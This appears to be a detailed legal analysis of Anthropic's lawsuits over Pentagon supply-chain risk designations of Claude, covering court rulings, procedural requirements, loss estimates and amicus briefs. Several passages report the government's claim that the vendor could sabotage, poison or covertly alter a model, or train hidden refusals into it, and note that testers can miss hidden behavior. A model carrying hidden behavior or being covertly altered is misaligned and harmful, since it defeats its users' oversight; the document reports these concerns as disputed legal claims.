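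### The steps § 3252 requires

In § 3252, Congress let the Pentagon skip the usual debarment process but imposed other checks. The U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* allows the Secretary to use the power "only after" completing them. The Pentagon's procurement regulations (DFARS) add further steps in *Determination and notification*.

| Requirement | Source | What officials did |
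|---|---|---|
| Consult procurement or other relevant officials | Statute | The officials who recommended the designation wrote that they had done so |
| Obtain a joint recommendation from the acquisition chief and the chief information officer | Regulation | The two officials provided one |
| Base that recommendation on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | Regulation | The officials used a memo by Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering |
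| Find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security | Statute and regulation | Hegseth made this finding |
| Find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | Statute and regulation | Hegseth made this finding but named no alternatives |
| Notify congressional committees and discuss the less intrusive measures considered | Statute and regulation | Hegseth sent six identical letters without this discussion |

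All of this happened after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation in a post on February 27. The government argued that the post was not a final decision and that only the March 3 designation counted. Lin did not have to settle this in August, because she found the designation unlawful even if the two were considered together.

### Less intrusive measures

In his determination and letters, Hegseth repeated the statute's wording that less intrusive measures "are not reasonably available." But neither he nor the officials who advised him wrote down which measures they had considered or why those would not work. Michael later told the court that the Pentagon had considered less restrictive means, but did not describe any. Lin cited a Ninth Circuit decision that an agency breaks the law when it gives "mere lip service" to a standard without applying it.

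At the March hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that the letters to Congress did not contain the required discussion of alternatives. Lin inferred that Hegseth had not properly considered the alternatives, since he was required to describe any he had considered. He could have considered them without writing anything down, but Congress required a written discussion so that its committees would know whether he had.

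The Pentagon had several options short of the designation. It could have kept the version of Claude it had already tested and refused new models until it finished its audit. It could have limited Claude to less sensitive systems, or required Anthropic to disclose any refusals it had trained into Claude Gov, with penalties for hiding them. It could also have removed Claude through ordinary procurement, with the company's help.

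Section 3252 offers narrower options. It defines an exclusion as an action taken "in the course of conducting a covered procurement," such as withholding consent for a contractor to use a particular subcontractor. If officials were worried about Claude in one weapons system, they could have kept Anthropic out of that system's contract without declaring its products a risk across all covered systems.

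Officials might have had good reasons to reject some of these ideas, since an old model falls behind its competitors, testers can miss hidden behavior, and a disclosure rule depends on the supplier's honesty. But they needed to give those reasons when they made the decision. The requirement would mean little if the Secretary could satisfy it by copying a sentence from the statute.

### The missing intelligence assessment

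Michael said that his office had taken over supply chain risk assessments for AI because of its expertise and several reorganizations in 2025. Lin was not persuaded. Michael did not say that the under secretary for intelligence was unavailable or that the Pentagon had amended its regulation.

There was a practical case for asking Michael, who oversaw research and engineering and knew better than anyone else at the Pentagon how Anthropic had behaved in the talks. But he was also negotiating against the company he was judging. An intelligence official with no part in the negotiations might have asked for evidence that Anthropic planned sabotage, and how the company could reach a model on a classified network.

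This violation is less serious than the failure to discuss alternatives because the statute no longer requires the intelligence assessment, which Lin did not mention. The statute did require it when the Pentagon described the procedure in the Federal Register (2013). According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Congress removed that requirement in December 2024, along with the requirement for a joint recommendation. The Pentagon's regulation still contains both, so the government could argue on appeal that the regulation is left over from the old law. Lin would presumably answer that an agency has to follow its own rules until it changes them.

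Congress kept the requirement to consider less intrusive measures when it made those changes, so the government has no similar excuse for ignoring it.

### Was the explanation genuine?

The Administrative Procedure Act also forbids arbitrary and capricious decisions. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a decision is arbitrary and capricious if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider or gave an implausible explanation. Lin found that the Pentagon's reasons were implausible and contrary to the evidence, and that it had ignored an important part of the problem by not considering alternatives.

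Lin also found that the stated reasons were pretextual, meaning they were not the real ones. Judges rarely find pretext, because officials are allowed to have more than one motive and to prefer a result before they have studied it. Lin relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The Court found that the reason given did not match the decision.

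Lin relied mainly on the timing. Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, Michael's memo is dated the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. Apart from papers written for the lawsuit, the government's only supporting document from before that Monday was a vendor's preliminary due diligence report dated February 26. Lin found that the report contained no evidence of the risks the Pentagon claimed.

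The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed the Biden administration to end a program that made asylum seekers wait in Mexico, even though officials had wanted to end it from the start. Such a preference does not make a decision unlawful, but Lin noted that the officials in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering the issue. Hegseth had also told his staff to designate Anthropic rather than study whether they should.

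Michael's email to Amodei on the morning of March 4 is harder to explain. His memo calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" was dated two days earlier, and the company had not yet received the designation. In the email, Michael sent new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He thanked Amodei for replying quickly and said he hoped the draft would work because he was "running out of time."

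The email fits the government's position in March that it would not have acted if Anthropic had signed. It does not fit the government's later position that the company might poison a model regardless of the contract's terms, because someone who feared that would have had little reason to seek a new agreement quickly.

Courts normally judge an agency's decision on the administrative record, meaning the documents officials had before them, and the email was not in it. Lin admitted the email under an exception for bad faith, but said she would have found pretext without it. That makes her ruling safer on appeal, because the government would also have to rebut the evidence of timing and the missing analysis.

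Like Amodei, Lin thought Hegseth's two threats at the February 24 meeting were inconsistent. The Defense Production Act would have forced Anthropic to keep supplying the military, which would be strange to propose if the government feared that the company would corrupt its next model.

Her order also described how the government had worked with Anthropic since the designation. In April, the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and discussed possible collaboration with the White House. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model. These dealings are weaker evidence of pretext than the email because they came later and involved other officials. Those officials may also have decided that the model was worth the risk. But the government offered no evidence to explain why it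 would seek such work from a company it considered an intolerable threat.

### Were the errors harmless?

According to Lin, Hegseth and the Pentagon had conceded by the time of the August judgment that they made procedural errors. They argued that the errors had made no difference. Lin did not list the errors they had conceded.

The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to take account of harmless error, so a judge will not overturn a decision because of a mistake that plainly did not matter, such as a wrong file number on a required notice. The government argued that a fuller analysis would not have changed the Secretary's mind because there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action." It also pointed out that Congress had not asked for more information after receiving his letters.

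Lin applied a strict Ninth Circuit test, under which an error is harmless only if it "clearly had no bearing" on the procedure or the outcome. She reasoned that Hegseth had committed himself based on incomplete information and might have reconsidered if he had known more. Congress's silence proved little because its committees had not received the discussion that might have prompted questions.

The test makes sense here because the missing steps were the ones most likely to reveal a mistake. To explain why the Pentagon could not just keep its tested version of Claude, an official would first have had to find out that Anthropic could not alter it. The government's argument also weakened its position elsewhere in the case. If Hegseth had firmly made up his mind on February 27, the missing steps might have mattered less, but the memo and recommendation that followed would look more like paperwork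 for a decision he had already made.

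## Why did one court halt a designation in March and another refuse in April?

Thirteen days after Lin's ruling, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge. Both courts accepted that the company would probably lose money it could never recover. But Lin also saw continuing constitutional injuries and almost no harm to the government from halting the designation, while the D.C. Circuit saw a mostly financial loss for Anthropic and serious harm to a military at war.

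### Anthropic's loss estimates

Nearly all the figures came from Anthropic's own executives. Chief financial officer Krishna Rao, chief commercial officer Paul Smith and public sector head Ramasamy gave sworn declarations when the company sued on March 9. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* (2026) summarized their main estimates.

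| Loss | Who swore to it | What the figure covers or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue | Rao | Customers stop using Claude only in their work for the Pentagon |
| 50 to 100 percent of revenue from defense contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon | Rao | Those customers stop dealing with Anthropic altogether |
| "Multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue | Rao | All customers, adjusted for how likely each is to read the measures in the broadest way |
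| More than $150 million in annual recurring revenue | Ramasamy | Existing and expected Pentagon contracts |
| Much or all of an expected $500 million or more in annual recurring revenue from the public sector | Ramasamy | Defense contractors cut ties |
| More than $100 million in expected future sales | Smith | One partner replaced Claude in a project for the Food and Drug Administration |

Rao's forecast ranged from hundreds of millions to several billion dollars because it was unclear how customers would react. In the extracts published in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*, Rao tied the low figure to a "narrow reading" of the measures, which would bar Claude only from Pentagon work. Anthropic had given its customers the same reading of the law after Hegseth's post. The high figure reflected the possibility that customers would avoid the company entirely to protect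 their government business.

Such customers had some reason to be nervous. Hegseth had told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, and an investor told Rao that the Pentagon had contacted several of the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude.

Rao also worried about investors. Anthropic had earned more than $5 billion since it began selling its models but had raised more than $60 billion to fund its operations. If customers left, investors might hold back. Anthropic would then have less money to train its next models, and more customers would leave. Rao said this would be "almost impossible to reverse."

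Anthropic had already lost some business. In her March opinion, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that three customers with government contracts had ended their agreements with Anthropic or been told by the government to do so. Three deals worth more than $180 million had fallen apart just before closing. The Standard's summary used a milder word, describing talks of about that value with financial institutions as "disrupted." Another customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company halved a $10 million one because of the "situation" with the Pentagon.

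More than 100 business customers also contacted Anthropic with what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt." Customers can raise concerns without cancelling, so this is better evidence of damage to Anthropic's reputation than of lost revenue.

The executives had an interest in high estimates and made them only ten days after the posts, so the individual deals are more reliable evidence than the forecasts. In April, Anthropic said its run-rate revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, had passed $30 billion, according to Outlook Business' *From Airbnb to Anthropic*. The measures therefore probably hadn't crippled the business by then, as Lin had feared. But the figure doesn't show how much more Anthropic would have sold without them, and Lin's injunction took effect at the start of that month.

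### Why Lin found irreparable harm

Lin relied on more than Anthropic's financial losses. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, losing a constitutional right is itself an irreparable injury. As with its retaliation claim, Anthropic did not have to show that the measures had silenced it. Lin also counted the damage to the company's reputation and customer goodwill, which a later payment might not restore.

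She rejected the government's suggestion that Anthropic could recover the money in the Court of Federal Claims, because the company was challenging policies, not trying to enforce a contract.

Lin saw little harm to the government, because the Pentagon could still remove Claude from its systems if it feared sabotage. The government also argued that the public suffers when officials cannot carry out the laws Congress has passed. She replied that the public has a strong interest in officials obeying those laws. Quoting an earlier case, she wrote that the government "cannot suffer harm from an injunction that merely ends an unlawful practice."

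That last point depends on whether she was right that the measures were probably unlawful. If the Section 3252 designation was valid, halting it did harm the Pentagon, which lost a quick way to keep Claude out of the national security systems that other companies build for it.

### The outside briefs

Dozens of groups and individuals filed briefs in the two courts, and nearly all of them supported Anthropic. According to Anthropic's opening brief in the Washington case, no group or individual had filed a brief there supporting the government by April 22, although the deadline for such briefs was still two weeks away.

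Twenty-two former military leaders, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, warned in a brief that "sudden uncertainty" about a technology embedded in many military platforms could disrupt planning and endanger soldiers during operations (Newsday, 2026). *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they also thought the designation would damage the Pentagon's partnerships with technology companies. Lin cited their brief as credible evidence that the measures would hurt military readiness.

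She also cited the Google and OpenAI employees who feared that the measures would discourage open debate about AI's dangers. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was among them, as Nolan reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). Their support is more persuasive because their employers compete with Anthropic and could have gained from its exclusion. But they wrote in their personal capacities and agreed with Anthropic about the two restrictions, so they were not neutral.

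Small developers had the more practical complaint that they could not tell where Claude had been used. In *Motion of ACT* (2026), the trade group ACT | The App Association described a defense contractor's programmer whose software relies on more than 800 open-source packages and who cannot know which of them were written or repaired with Claude Code. It also described a supplier whose project management tool came from a company that had rebuilt it with Claude. The group said its members lacked the lawyers to interpret unclear orders and would never recover the money they spent replacing software. Lima-Strong and Hendrix noted reports that most of the group's funding comes from Apple.

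Four larger trade associations made a similar argument in TechNet's *Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations* (2026). They asked whether a cloud company with military contracts could still offer Claude to purely commercial customers. They also complained that the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but given contractors no comparable period. Microsoft, a major government contractor and Anthropic partner, asked for a pause so that contractors would not have to change their products immediately.

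These briefs show how much confusion the measures caused, but most of it came from Hegseth's contractor ban. Once Lin's injunction blocked the ban, there was much less reason to worry about purely commercial work. The worry about programming tools remained because the government read the Section 4713 designation broadly.

### The April 8 order

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay on March 11, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks appeals court stay of Pentagon supply-chain risk designation* (2026). The Justice Department opposed the stay and argued that the company would not suffer irreparable harm, according to the headline of MLex's *Anthropic won't be irreparably harmed by risk designation, US government says*.

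On April 8, D.C. Circuit judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao denied the stay in an *Order* (2026) with an unsigned statement of reasons. They rejected at least part of the government's position on irreparable harm. Anthropic had documented "potentially significant financial losses," especially if other agencies followed the Pentagon's lead, and it had no way to recover them.

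But they thought Anthropic's interests were "primarily financial in nature." In their view, a hearing before the designation would have mattered to the company only as a way to keep profitable contracts. They also treated the alleged retaliation as a financial harm, because Anthropic had not shown that it had stopped speaking during the lawsuit.

The judges also doubted the size of the losses. They quoted Amodei's public assurance that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and his message telling employees that Claude had reached second place in the App Store. They cited an article suggesting that the $200 million Anthropic had given up might prove to be "the best marketing spend in Silicon Valley for years."

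Amodei's assurance was a fair point against the largest forecast. It doesn't contradict Rao's declaration, though, because Amodei was explaining what the designation legally covered and Rao was predicting what frightened customers would do. App downloads are weak evidence of whether a defense contractor will sign a contract.

On the other side, the judges gave several reasons why a stay would harm the government:

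- It would make the military "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor" during a major conflict.
- Anthropic had ruled out uses of Claude that the Pentagon considered essential.
- The Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates to a model with built-in safeguards against uses the company thought harmful.
- The two sides had recently disagreed about whether the existing policy allowed certain military uses, and Amodei had publicly accused the department of lying.

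The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, and found that the balance favored the government. The order did not name the war, but the war in Iran had begun shortly after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures. The judges also cited *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court deferred to the President on national security and upheld his restrictions on travel from several countries.

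The judges did not decide whether the designation was lawful. They wrote that Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges" and that its petition involved "novel and difficult questions," including what counts as a supply chain risk under § 4713. They had found little helpful precedent on these questions. Because the case was serious and Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm in the meantime, they agreed to hear it quickly. Anthropic had to file its opening brief by April 22 and the government its response by May 6, with oral argument on May 19. Bloomberg Government reported that Anthropic welcomed the schedule.

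The judges told both sides to address three questions:

- Does the court have jurisdiction over the petition?
- Has the government taken or directed any specific "covered procurement actions" against Anthropic?
- Can Anthropic affect how its models work, before or after it delivers them or their updates to the Pentagon?

The jurisdiction question depended partly on the procurement question because the law lets the D.C. Circuit review "covered procurement actions," such as excluding a company from a contract. If the designation was only a finding that would support such actions later, Anthropic might have sued too early.

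The question about the models concerned the facts behind the Pentagon's fear of sabotage. In *Two Courts, Two Postures*, Lee, Ramsden and colleagues (2026) pointed out that Lin had relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not access Claude once it was running on classified systems. They thought the Section 4713 designation would be hard to defend if the D.C. Circuit read the evidence the same way. But the judges had also asked about the period before delivery, when Anthropic trains the model and has much more control over it. That let the government make its better argument, and the court upheld the designation in September.

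### Where the difference came from

The courts reached different results partly because they were reviewing different measures. Lin was considering a designation, a government-wide ban, and a ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit was considering only Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work, and Lin's injunction had already been blocking the other measures for six days. By Rao's figures, losing Pentagon work put hundreds of millions of dollars at risk. "Relatively contained" is a reasonable description of that loss for a company whose annual sales were running above $30 billion.

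But Lin also halted the Section 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit left in place the Section 4713 designation, which came out of the same dispute and covered more systems. The scope of the measures therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

Section 4713 mattered mainly because it sent the case to a different court, the D.C. Circuit. The wording of the two statutes explains very little of the difference in outcomes, because the D.C. Circuit did not interpret § 4713 in April. The government also argued that § 4713 left the court no power to grant a stay, but the judges did not need to decide this because they refused the stay anyway.

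The two courts also applied similar legal tests, weighing the same four factors and placing the burden on Anthropic. But Lee and colleagues argued that the test for a stay is stricter when a company wants to halt a final agency decision, and that difference may have had some effect.

Anthropic's requests to the two courts were also similar. Lin suspended a designation and left the Pentagon free to replace Claude, and a stay from the D.C. Circuit could have done the same. A group of former judges had made this point in a brief quoted by the television station KVIA, writing that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic." But the D.C. Circuit thought a stay would make the military keep dealing with the company.

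The D.C. Circuit's concern is more convincing about contractors' use of Claude than about the Pentagon's own. Without the designation, the Pentagon could still have stopped using Claude, but officials might have had to negotiate with each contractor separately during a war. The judges could have suspended the designation and added a clause like Lin's to protect the Pentagon's ordinary procurement powers, but they did not discuss that option.

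The larger difference was how the courts treated the merits. Lin first found that the government had probably violated the Constitution, and this counted heavily in Anthropic's favor when she weighed the harm. The D.C. Circuit weighed the harm without deciding whether the designation was probably illegal, so it could give full weight to the government's interest in keeping the designation. That would have been harder if it had first agreed with Lin about retaliation.

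The courts also treated the war differently. Lin did not discuss it when weighing the harms, because she thought the Pentagon could protect itself by dropping Claude. The D.C. Circuit made the war central and deferred to the Pentagon's judgment about what the military needed. There is a good case for that deference, since judges know little about running a war and a mistake could get people killed.

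Still, the Pentagon had given itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it expected to keep using the model during the conflict with or without a stay. The former military leaders thought the sudden move against Anthropic endangered operations. The judges counted Anthropic's updates as a reason for caution, but they also asked both sides to explain whether the company could use them to affect the models. An appeals court may have to rule on an emergency request before it knows the answer to such a question, so the April order is weak evidence that the Pentagon's fear was justified.

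### How both orders could be in force

The law firm Kilpatrick saw "tension" between the two rulings (*Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*, 2026). A law professor who posted the April order on The Volokh Conspiracy the day it was issued was still trying to work out how it affected Lin's injunction.

The D.C. Circuit's April refusal had no legal effect on Lin's March injunction. The court was not reviewing her decision, and it only left in place the Section 4713 designation, which she had not blocked.

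The Pentagon could therefore obey both courts by excluding Anthropic under § 4713 alone. Other agencies could resume using Claude as long as the President's order remained blocked.

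## What did the final judgment in August add?

Lin's own case continued while the D.C. Circuit considered the Section 4713 designation. On August 27, she issued a 59-page order granting Anthropic summary judgment on four of its five claims, although not against every agency it had sued. In March, she had only predicted that Anthropic would win, but now she ruled that the government had broken the law, and she replaced her temporary injunction with a permanent one.

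### What summary judgment requires

A judge who grants a preliminary injunction decides quickly, on incomplete evidence, and can reach a different conclusion later. Normally the claimant must then prove its case at a trial, where witnesses testify and a judge or jury decides whom to believe. Summary judgment ends a claim without a trial if the two sides have no genuine dispute about any important fact and the law entitles one of them to win. A dispute is genuine if a reasonable jury could side with the party opposing summary judgment, and the judge must draw reasonable inferences in that party's favor.

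Anthropic's staff had sworn that the company could not alter Claude on a classified network, and the government offered no witness who swore to having seen it do so. If a Pentagon engineer had given such testimony, Lin would probably have needed a trial to decide who was right.

Claims under the Administrative Procedure Act rarely go to trial. Instead, the judge reads the documents the agency had when it acted and decides whether they could legally support its decision.

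Anthropic asked for summary judgment on June 10, and the government did the same two weeks later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. At the July 30 hearing, Lin told the lawyers that the evidence looked much as it had in March and that the government's position had, if anything, worsened, Parloff reported.

Lin's findings on motive are the hardest to reconcile with this standard. She read "strong-arm" in the two posts as a complaint about public pressure, and called that reading the "most straightforward interpretation of the record." A judge weighing evidence after a trial might use that phrase, but on summary judgment the government was entitled to any reasonable reading that favored it. Her conclusion on but-for causation is easier to defend, because the government had the burden of proof on that issue.

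### The full record and the "backdoor" claim

Since March, the government had compiled and certified the full administrative record, which has more than 1,500 numbered pages. It includes the emails between Amodei and Michael, press coverage of the dispute, and agency messages telling staff to stop using Claude. Lin still called the record "slim," because the government's whole rationale was in the four-page Michael memo.

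The government had no comparable document for Trump's order. At the hearing, Lin said she saw nothing in the record from February 27 or earlier about whether Anthropic posed a threat. Harlow, the government's lawyer, told her to evaluate the order on the face of Trump's post. The government's defense of a ban across all federal agencies therefore relied on a post in which Trump had attacked the company's politics.

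By the summer, the government had also dropped the Michael memo's main warning, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated this as a concession that the risk was "entirely unfounded."

The government's change of argument made summary judgment much easier to grant. The government did not argue that the memo put Anthropic's technical evidence in dispute. Lin added that such an argument would have failed, because an official's assertion does not create a genuine dispute when nothing in the record supports it. She also counted the change as a sign that the Pentagon's stated reasons were a pretext.

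That last inference is somewhat harsh. Michael had also warned in the memo about an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" to a new model, so the lawyers did not invent their remaining argument for the lawsuit. But it had been a secondary concern there.

The government also complained that Anthropic's Ramasamy should have sent his explanation of the technology to the Pentagon instead of filing it in court. Lin thought this made little sense, because Anthropic learned the Pentagon's reasons only after it sued.

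### What Anthropic won and lost

Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence that the National Endowment for the Arts, the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board or the Executive Office of the President had carried out the measures. Lin ruled for all four on every claim. Her March injunction had covered all of them except the Executive Office. The table shows the rulings on Anthropic's claims against the other 14 agencies.

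| Claim | Result | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| First Amendment retaliation | Won | All 14 |
| Due process | Won | All 14 |
| Administrative Procedure Act, over the Section 3252 designation and the contractor ban | Won | The Pentagon, the only agency whose actions this claim concerned |
| Administrative Procedure Act, under Section 558 | Won against nine | The Pentagon; the Departments of the Treasury, State, Energy and Homeland Security; the General Services Administration; the Office of Personnel Management; the Nuclear Regulatory Commission; the Federal Housing Finance Agency |
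| Administrative Procedure Act, under Section 558 | Lost against five | The Departments of Health and Human Services, Commerce, and Veterans Affairs; the Securities and Exchange Commission; NASA |
| Separation of powers | Lost | All 14 |

Lin did not rule on some of Anthropic's other constitutional arguments because she did not need to. These were its claims that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint, retaliated against it for petitioning the government, and taken its property without due process. If an appeals court rejected Lin's reasoning on retaliation or liberty, Anthropic could ask the courts to consider them.

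### The contractor ban

By August, the government had conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic. But it argued that Lin could not review the ban, because the Administrative Procedure Act generally lets courts set aside only "final" agency actions, meaning those that complete the agency's decision-making and have legal consequences. The government said Hegseth so clearly lacked the power to issue such a broad order that he could not have meant it literally.

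Lin disagreed, because Hegseth ran the department, had written that the ban took effect immediately, and had never withdrawn it. Contractors also had a practical reason to obey, since the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its suppliers and could quietly stop hiring companies that kept working with Anthropic. Lin cited a case in which the D.C. Circuit treated an Environmental Protection Agency press release as a binding rule. The release had announced that the agency would not consider outside studies that tested pesticides on people.

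She also saw the argument as circular. If an order did not count as final because the official lacked authority to issue it, courts could never strike down the orders that most clearly exceed an official's authority.

### The Section 558 claim

Section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act bars a federal agency from imposing a sanction or issuing an order unless it acts within its powers and "as authorized by law." Anthropic relied on this section against the agencies that had cut ties with the company. Under the Act, courts cannot review a president's own orders, but they can review what agencies do to carry them out.

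The agencies replied that they were "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping." On this view, removing Claude from staff computers is no more a sanction than switching word processors. That would be a good argument if an agency had compared several models and chosen one other than Claude.

Lin thought the context ruled it out, because officials had said openly why they were acting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products at the President's direction, and a State Department message also cited the President. With these decisions, Anthropic immediately lost each agency as a client and could no longer seek its business.

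Lin ruled that the agencies' orders were not "authorized by law" because they violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The Section 558 claim therefore depends on the constitutional claims and would probably fail on appeal if those claims failed.

Anthropic lost this claim where an agency had taken only interim steps. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, had suspended access to Claude "until further guidance is received." Other cases were closer. Lin treated the Office of Personnel Management's decision to block Claude as a final order. But she found too little evidence of a final decision at the Securities and Exchange Commission, where staff received instructions to make sure nobody could see or use Claude on the agency's website. The distinction made little difference to Anthropic, since it still won its constitutional claims against both agencies.

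### Why the separation of powers claim failed

Anthropic also argued that Trump had no power to issue his order. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. The Court held that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. Anthropic said that neither allowed Trump to ban a company from every federal agency.

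Lin found that the company had not developed this argument enough to win. It had cited four federal contracting statutes in passing, but had not brought a claim that Trump violated any of them. It also could not simply relabel a breach of those statutes as a constitutional violation, because the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that a president who exceeds his statutory authority does not necessarily violate the Constitution.

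Anthropic's only remaining argument, which it made briefly, was that Congress controls federal spending. Lin thought this did not show that Trump had clearly exceeded whatever background authority the Constitution gives him.

Lin held only that Anthropic had failed to prove this claim, not that a president may blacklist any company he likes. A later claimant might succeed by showing that an order violated a particular procurement law. Still, the result helps the government. Lin found Trump's order unlawful because it punished speech and because Anthropic got no hearing. A president who ordered agencies to drop a supplier for a genuine security reason, after hearing its side, would have a much better defense.

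### The final relief

Lin issued the relief in a separate order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she declared that the government had violated the First Amendment, the Due Process Clause and the Administrative Procedure Act, and she barred it from carrying out its directives. She also vacated, or canceled, the Section 3252 designation, the contractor ban, and the steps other agencies had taken to implement Trump's order.

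The government objected that a court cannot issue a declaratory judgment against a president. Lin answered that Trump was not a defendant and that the relief was directed at the agencies, as it had been in *Youngstown*.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the designation should stay in force while the Pentagon reconsidered it. Courts sometimes return a flawed decision to an agency without canceling it, especially if canceling it would cause serious disruption. The Ninth Circuit once did so because it feared regional blackouts. Harlow thought the Pentagon would probably fix any deficiencies and designate Anthropic again. The D.C. Circuit had let the label on the Chinese technology company Hesai stand for similar reasons, after finding only procedural errors.

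Lin canceled the designation because the Pentagon's errors went beyond procedure. She had found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, and the government had shown no harm from her injunction, which had halted the designation for five months.

The judge sent the designation back to the Pentagon, so officials may reconsider it. Mongan, Anthropic's lawyer, did not formally object, though he saw no viable way for them to designate the company lawfully. Officials would need some basis for suspecting sabotage as well as better paperwork.

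The government argued that canceling the designation made an injunction unnecessary. In *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court said a court should not add an injunction if a milder remedy is sufficient. But canceling agency actions would not have dealt with Trump's order, which agencies could have started to follow again. Lin also wanted to guard against further retaliation.

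To justify a permanent injunction, Anthropic had to show it had suffered irreparable harm. The government pointed out that the company was still speaking freely, that its valuation had risen, and that agencies had not yet terminated its contracts. Lin replied that her March order explained all this. Her reply is reasonable, but it means nobody could observe how Anthropic would have fared over the summer without the order. She relied on the constitutional violations and on the company's own forecast of billions of dollars in lost revenue, which the government had not rebutted.

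The August judgment went further than the March order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which barred the government's conduct only "pending final resolution" of the case. It ended the designation, which Lin had only suspended in March and which could have taken effect again if the government had won.

The judgment was slightly narrower, however. Lin exempted the agencies that had taken no part in the measures, as well as the Federal Housing Finance Agency's work as conservator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The government had argued that a statute barred her from interfering in that role, and Anthropic had not responded.

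As in March, the Pentagon could switch suppliers by lawful means and the Section 4713 designation stayed in force, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology.

### An appeal of the judgment

The government asked Lin to delay the permanent injunction for seven days, as she had delayed the preliminary one. She refused because the government had been complying with the earlier order for more than five months and had not identified any irreparable harm.

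The government normally has 60 days to appeal a judgment like this one, which gave it until October 26. A Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary dated October 19 mentioned no appeal of the August judgment, but the government still had a week to file one.

The earlier appeal, over the March injunction, was to stay on hold until the D.C. Circuit case ended. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for rehearing en banc on October 13, and that case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The government's 21 days to propose next steps in the Ninth Circuit had therefore probably not begun.

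If the Ninth Circuit reviews the August judgment, the Section 3252 designation will be the hardest measure for the government to revive. Lin found that it violated the Constitution, Section 3252 and the Administrative Procedure Act, and the government would have to overcome all of those findings to restore it in full. Trump's order was much broader, but the ruling against it rests only on free speech and due process because the separation of powers claim failed.

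## Why did the appeals court in Washington uphold the other designation?

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 that the Pentagon had lawfully excluded Claude from its supply chain under § 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that a supplier can pose a supply chain risk under that law without intending harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law covers only subversive and deceptive acts.

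Katsas and Rao also rejected the free speech and due process claims that Anthropic had won before Lin four weeks earlier. The two supply chain laws are worded differently, which explains part of the disagreement between the courts, but on the constitutional claims the courts drew opposite conclusions from many of the same facts.

### The May hearing and the second petition

The three judges who had refused in April to suspend the designation heard the case on May 19. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, asked Anthropic's lawyer many questions, including whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth.

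Katsas said that even without the "crazy rhetoric" and the worry about a real-time kill switch, the Pentagon would still have a concern because "the model is unpredictable," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Axios pointed out that other companies' models are opaque too. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, cited trust as a reason for singling out Anthropic. She said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" and described the company's posture in the negotiations as increasingly hostile.

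Anthropic had filed its first petition, against the original designation, on March 9. It also contested the designation within the Pentagon, but Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider it. Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, reported that the company then filed a "protective" petition against that refusal. Companies do this so that they won't have missed the deadline if a court later says they should have challenged the newer decision. The D.C. Circuit combined the two cases on June 24 and took more briefs over the summer.

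In September, the appeals court denied both petitions on the merits, although its judges had raised doubts in April about whether they had jurisdiction.

### What "manipulate" and "deny" mean

Section 4713 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product at some stage between its design and its retirement, in a way that would "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works. Anthropic argued that Congress wrote this definition to guard against hostile states and other bad actors, so the government had to show ill intent.

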